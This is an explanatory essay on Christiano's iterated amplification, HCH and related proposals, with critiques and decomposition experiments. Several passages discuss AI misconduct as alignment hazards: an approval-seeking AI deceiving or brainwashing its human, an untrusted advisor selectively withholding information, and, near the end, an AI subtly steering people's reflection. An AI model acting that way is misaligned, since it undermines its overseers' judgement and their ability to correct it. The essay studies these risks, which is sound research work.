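The paper doesn't cite the blog post. Christiano and colleagues compare their method to Expert Iteration and AlphaZero, in which a program searches for good moves in a game and trains a network to find them without the search. Those methods have an external objective, such as winning the game. In iterated amplification, the goal is only implicit in how the human splits questions and combines answers. If all goes well, they write, the trained model will approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the human. That is very close to HCH, though the model learns only the team's final answers and may reach them differently.

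The result shows that a model can learn long computations from examples of single steps, even though the answers it trains on keep changing. The researchers acknowledged that it does not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks into smaller ones.

### What became of it

Iterated amplification became a component of other proposals. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes combining it with oversight, where Amp(M), a human helped by the model, regularly checks the model. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano went after OpenAI, has worked on a rather different problem. ARC says it aims to work out how a model behaves from its internal structure, and one of its rules is never to assume that a low error on 100 random inputs means a low average error.

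Cole Wyeth made a more direct attempt to repair the idea in 2025, with help from Abram Demski. Wyeth says his proposal, adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, owes a lot to HCH and iterated amplification, which he considers too unstable to work. A person consults an AI advisor slightly smarter than they are, under strict rules about which advice to accept. Developers then train a successor to imitate the person and advisor together, and the successor consults an even smarter advisor. The extra ability comes from the advisor, which may be hostile, rather than from copies of one model working together.

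Wyeth illustrates the rules with a choice between $6 and a gamble. The gamble picks one of ten coded numbers at random and pays $10 if the decoded number has a certain property, which half of all numbers have. Only the advisor can do the decoding. If it decodes seven of the numbers and all of them win, the gamble is worth at least $7 and the person should take it. If it decodes only five winners, it may have deliberately kept quiet about five losers, so the gamble might be worth only $5. But suppose the person knows that the advisor can't decode the other five either. Then it can't have hidden anything about them, they should win half the time, and the gamble is worth

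0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50

So a person can use advice from someone they don't trust if they know what the adviser can't compute. Wyeth later came to doubt that the plan would work, because a language model may have absorbed the results of an enormous amount of computation during training, which makes it very hard to say what it can't do.

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026; IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification), Byrnes writes that he never thought any of the amplification algorithms would work very well. He expects them to produce systems too weak to matter much to the problem of superintelligence, partly because he argues that imitation can't reproduce years of learning. One commenter replied that arguments of this kind may also rule out things language models can already do, since a recent model had probably solved an open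 mathematical problem. That is a fair challenge to low expectations of language models in general, but the commenter didn't show that the model's training resembled amplification.

Byrnes still wants to keep the idea of approval-directed agents, for a reason Demski gave in 2018. An AI that tries to get a good future evaluation from a human has a reason to deceive or brainwash them. If the AI instead judges its plans by what the human would think of them now, a plan to brainwash the human gets a low score, because the human hasn't been brainwashed yet.

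An AI might consider billions of plans, so a learned model of the human has to judge them. This model may be wrong, and it may be unable to judge plans that the human wouldn't understand. To address the second problem, Christiano proposed letting the human, Hugh, consult the AI, Arthur, but Byrnes doesn't think that would work.

Byrnes looks to human pride for another approach. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't want to win it by pretending to be honest, because the Hugh he imagines while making the plan would be appalled. Byrnes thinks that an innate reward in the human brain produces this kind of motivation, and that developers might be able to build something similar into an AI that learns as brains do. He says he doesn't know whether this could lead to a safe system. Another commenter asked what would correct the AI if the approval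 it imagined drifted away from what was good.

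## Would the answers be any good?

Even if Predict never makes a mistake, so that J equals R[J], J's answers may not be worth having, because people can agree completely with their own considered judgment and still be wrong. Christiano gives the example of a four-year-old.

### The four-year-old

Christiano considers a four-year-old who has a few days to answer a question about political economy and can consult a J that returns the child's own considered judgment. He expects the answer to be no better than the child's knee-jerk reaction. An adult with only a few seconds per question wouldn't do well either. But Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an adult with a few days has what he calls universality, meaning that consulting their own considered judgment leads to good answers on any question. Adults know to ask "How should I approach this question?", and a few days give them time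 to take in the reply.

Chess supports his view, because a four-year-old with J would still play terribly, while a careful adult would play perfectly and a cleverer one could do no better. Computers have a similar threshold, since a machine with a handful of basic instructions and enough memory can run any program.

But someone who can run any program still has to know which one to run. The rules of chess determine who has won, and political economy has no such rules. The adult has to judge whether an argument about tariffs is good, and J can't supply better judgment from outside, because its answers come from the same adult. Asking how to approach a question only helps people who can recognize a good method. A learned person in 1600 also knew to ask this and had days to spare. With J, they might have developed modern statistics, or they might have refined astrology in unlimited detail. It's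 hard to see how anyone could test which would have happened.

Christiano thinks our considered judgment is probably much wiser than we are, even without universality. This fallback claim is easier to believe, but it's a modest standard for a machine that will act on the answers.

Reflection also can't supply missing facts. J can't give the exact weight of Mars unless the human has enough data or can collect it in a few days. Christiano doubts that this matters much, since the right answer to "What should the machine do?" may be to run an experiment.

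### When J agrees with itself and is wrong

The equation J = R[J] can have many solutions. If a human answers every question by asking J the same question and copying the reply, then every possible J satisfies the equation.

More careful people can have a milder version of this problem. Suppose two chess positions lead only to each other, so the game is a draw. If J's answer is that white wins from both, a human who looks one move ahead will confirm it, but they would also confirm the answer that white wins from neither.

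Well-founded questions avoid this. Suppose each question has a level, and a human working on a level-n question consults J only about lower-level questions, so at level 0 the human doesn't consult J. If J and K are both fixed points, they agree at level 0, because the human's answers there don't depend on either. If they agree on everything below level n, the human gets the same help from both on a level-n question and writes the same answer, or the same possible answers with the same probabilities. So J and K agree at level n too, and by induction they agree everywhere.

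The human has to keep track of the levels. In the comments on *Humans consulting HCH*, a reader, Vaniver, suggested passing along a count of how many times a question has been subdivided, or the whole chain of questions so far. The human could then no longer ask J "What is the best X?" while working on that same question.

Christiano's extreme example of a bad fixed point is a "virus", V, an answer that leads anyone who reads it to answer their own question with V. If J returns V to every question, the human reads V and writes V, so J = R[J]. He thought this was unlikely, because people can answer some questions without J and probably wouldn't answer those with V. It's also unclear whether any such text exists. He found it more plausible that bad answers could spread through a network of related questions without copying themselves exactly.

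In 2018 the commenter cousin_it raised the same worry about HCH and added an example that doesn't involve hypnotic text. HCH could be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. A human who trusts that HCH has thought harder about the question might repeat the claim, including the part about the proof. The opposite claim would persist just as well. Christiano replied that if there is a bad solution, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer."

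The post suggests that the human can ask J before each step whether it might introduce an error, and can also ask whether reading a certain answer would lead them to make a mistake. But a J that returns V to every question will return V to these too, so the checks have to rest on something the human can settle alone.

Christiano compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where everything depends on whether the error-correcting step introduces more errors than it fixes. His intuition was that careful people could remove errors faster than they arise. A simple model shows what this requires. Let x be the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a check corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability d. After one check, the share of wrong answers is

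x′ = (1 − c)x + d(1 − x)

and repeated checks bring it toward d/(c + d). If c is 0.9 and d is 0.01, an error rate of 20% falls to 2.8% after one check and settles at about 1.1%. For a poor checker, with c and d both at 0.3, it rises to 50%. Christiano suggests that this kind of threshold may be another source of universality.

Error correction can work very well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. They treated each move as a separate question and sampled answers until one led by a set number of votes, and the system made no errors. If each vote is independently right 99% of the time, a wrong answer will be the first to lead by three votes about once in a million moves. If the required lead is four, that drops to about once in 96 million.

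These figures depend on the mistakes being independent. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, prove that checking reduces errors in certain networks, but their theory covers missing messages, not persuasive, confidently wrong ones like Christiano's virus. If one in a thousand wrong answers would convince every checker, checking won't remove those answers, and a brute-force search through a million wrong answers will find about a thousand of them.

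### Do many short efforts add up to one long one?

In the same 2018 discussion, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that HCH could solve with ten levels of people, if each had one day and could put ten questions to the level below. The total amount of work is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days

or about three million person-years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could also use pointers to earlier conversations. He added that it was hard to know and that most people weren't so optimistic.

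One doubter, cousin_it, pointed out that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at each level would typically do all day. Christiano didn't answer in that thread. Most of the three million years run in parallel, so a line of thought from the bottom level to the top passes through only ten working days. The person at the top has one day to understand whatever comes back. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from calculus to general relativity, and they had years to learn the earlier work.

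Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) turned this into a broader objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic in the morning and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no obvious everyday metaphor. They could act as the parts of a computer, each following simple rules, and the computer could run a program that does understand the method. But then the workers' good intentions would have no effect on what the program does, because none of them understands it.

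Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person in a room who knows no Chinese follows written rules for replying to messages in Chinese. The room may produce a good restaurant order, but the person inside can't make it an order for the food they want.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He thought harm comes from specific kinds of optimization, so he wanted to start with weak agents that do none of these and combine them without introducing any. He accepted that if the agents did set up a harmful optimization process, the original problem would return. It is hard for J's human to rule out such a process, since brute-force search is itself a powerful kind of optimization.

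Another of Yudkowsky's examples, closer to the equation J = R[J], is a program whose Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. We could train a network to predict the result of 100 rounds directly, run the program onward from there, and repeat. This only takes us to the point where the program's choice of moves stops changing. Without scores from actual games, we can't tell whether those moves are good. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long, but he thought that people, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

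Their disagreement is therefore about universality, which depends heavily on who the people are and how long they have. Yudkowsky thought a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, but he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel. Christiano wanted to find simple tasks on which his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differed, and test them.

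Some insights may not be reachable step by step. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu discusses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results and often couldn't explain how he had found them. Someone once asked him to find a house on a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, where the house numbers to its left have the same sum as those to its right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, and a human with J could find it by trying every street. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning can verify results like these, but sees no reason to think it could reproduce the intuition behind them.

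A perfect J offers a way around this if the result has a formal proof. The human can ask J whether any valid proof starts with a 0 and whether any starts with a 1, then the next human can ask about the second bit, and so on. For proofs of up to half a gigabyte, this takes about four billion steps, after which a program can check the proof. The humans need insight only to decide which theorem to try.

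HCH with a limited budget can't search like this. One commenter guessed that it would have to work out how a Ramanujan-like theorem prover reasons and then copy the method. This could take vastly more work than running the prover. Christiano had assumed that a small multiple of the prover's work would be enough.

### Experiments on splitting up work

In late 2018 Ought ran a relay in which programmers worked on mathematical programming problems for ten minutes each, then passed their notes and code to someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, 41 people took turns and none of them fixed a bug in one line of code. But most of the volunteers had little practice at this, and many problems got only a few turns, so the result is weak evidence about what skilled people could do.

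Ought (2020) later tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. One expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a true or false claim about it, supported by subclaims and quotes. Another chose quotes that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, and a claim counted as true if the judges' combined ratings for every step were high enough. The analysis used 2,722 judgments of 49 claims. Accuracy was 55% with the claim alone, 65% with quotes, and 69% with subclaims and quotes. Always answering "false" would have scored 51%. The researchers chose the cutoffs for these figures after seeing the data, and other cutoffs lowered the 69% to 59% or 55%.

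One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. This was clear from the whole review but hard to show in a short quote. J's human could attach the full review to the question, which can be a gigabyte long. That works for a film review, but nobody can read a gigabyte of text in a few days.

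Language models allow more controlled tests. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had a model reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. A single agent kept the whole history in its context and became less reliable as the history grew. In the divided version, a fresh agent took over every five steps with a summary from the previous one, and information could be lost in the handover. Anchan and Sen measured these two sources of error separately and predicted that dividing the work would work better than using a single agent beyond ten steps. It did at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tested, and the divided version's success rate was within nine percentage points of their prediction each time.

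Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, got a different result on questions that require combining several facts. With the same total amount of reasoning, one agent generally matched or beat five ways of dividing the work, except when the amount was too small for any useful reasoning. Their explanation is that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it was written from. This applies to every question J's human writes. But their comparison holds total effort fixed, and J's main advantage is that it adds effort without any extra work by the human.

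In the ledger task, nobody had to work out how to divide the problem. Anchan and Sen also describe a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which automated ways of dividing tasks usually did worse than sampling one model several times. On one task where the automated methods failed, an expert's way of dividing it raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Decomposition can work very well once someone knows how to divide the task, but working that out may take most of the effort of solving an unsolved problem.

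People also have to use the help well. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including factual questions and questions about whether an AI system had behaved safely. In one condition, a model split each question into subtasks, suggested answers where it was confident, and left the rest to the person. Accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5%, but on questions that the model got wrong alone, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison was observational, so the help may not explain all of the difference, and the model's task wasn't to predict anyone's considered judgment. Still, Christiano's hope depends on people being able to catch errors in the answers they consult, and these people caught fewer of the model's errors with its help.

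### Does reflection settle what we value?

Even if J's reasoning were flawless, what the machine should do would still depend on its user's values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the view that people should value whatever an idealized version of themselves would value. If a robot had "maximize paperclips" written into its code, we could imagine a smarter version with the same goal. But people have conflicting desires and intuitions rather than a single written goal, so different ways of idealizing a person may produce different values.

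Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. It is unclear whether their idealized self reads the novel, because they would consider its effect brainwashing beforehand and insight afterward. Carlsmith argues that it doesn't help to ask which idealization their idealized self would choose, because someone who has become an egoist can easily approve of the process that made them one.

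This is a problem for J = R[J] too, because the equation only requires J to agree with the human who consults it. If J's answers always persuade the human of egoism, an egoistic J may satisfy the equation as well as an altruistic one. Christiano removes some of the ambiguity by specifying a particular person in particular surroundings, but the same person might have a different considered judgment a year later, or after reading the novel.

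Carlsmith still thinks it's unlikely that many of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and that he can learn something from them where most of them agree. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agreed that idealized judgment is a useful heuristic but doesn't really work as a definition of what is good. He preferred to idealize in small steps, each of which supports the next.

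Christiano's later proposals rely on the reflection people actually carry out. The AI would keep people safe, let them deliberate however they want, keep as many options open as possible, and then do what they ask. He wanted to avoid the 2012 proposal's reliance on a person in very strange circumstances, and he thought real people should be easier for an AI to predict. Ideally, nobody would have reason to suspect they were a hypothetical person choosing an AI's goal.

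But a hypothetical person is out of the AI's reach, and real people aren't. If the AI's goal is to satisfy whatever people eventually conclude, it has a reason to interfere with their thinking. To prevent this, Christiano suggested asking people about short periods, such as an hour. They would look at the person they became and say how much of what they value was lost in the change. If k is the share that survives each hour and U is their final score for the outcome, the AI would maximize

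U × k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

If every hour preserves 99.999%, a year preserves about 92%. If the AI kills someone and replaces them with a robot accomplice, the fraction preserved in that hour, k, is zero, and nothing that happens later can make up for it.

Christiano expected this formula to have many problems. It also works only if people notice the interference. An AI that understands a subtle way of influencing people that they don't understand could change their conclusions while every hour still gets a high score. So people, with whatever help they have, need to understand everything relevant that the AI understands about what is happening to them. Christiano called this "the meat of the safety problem."
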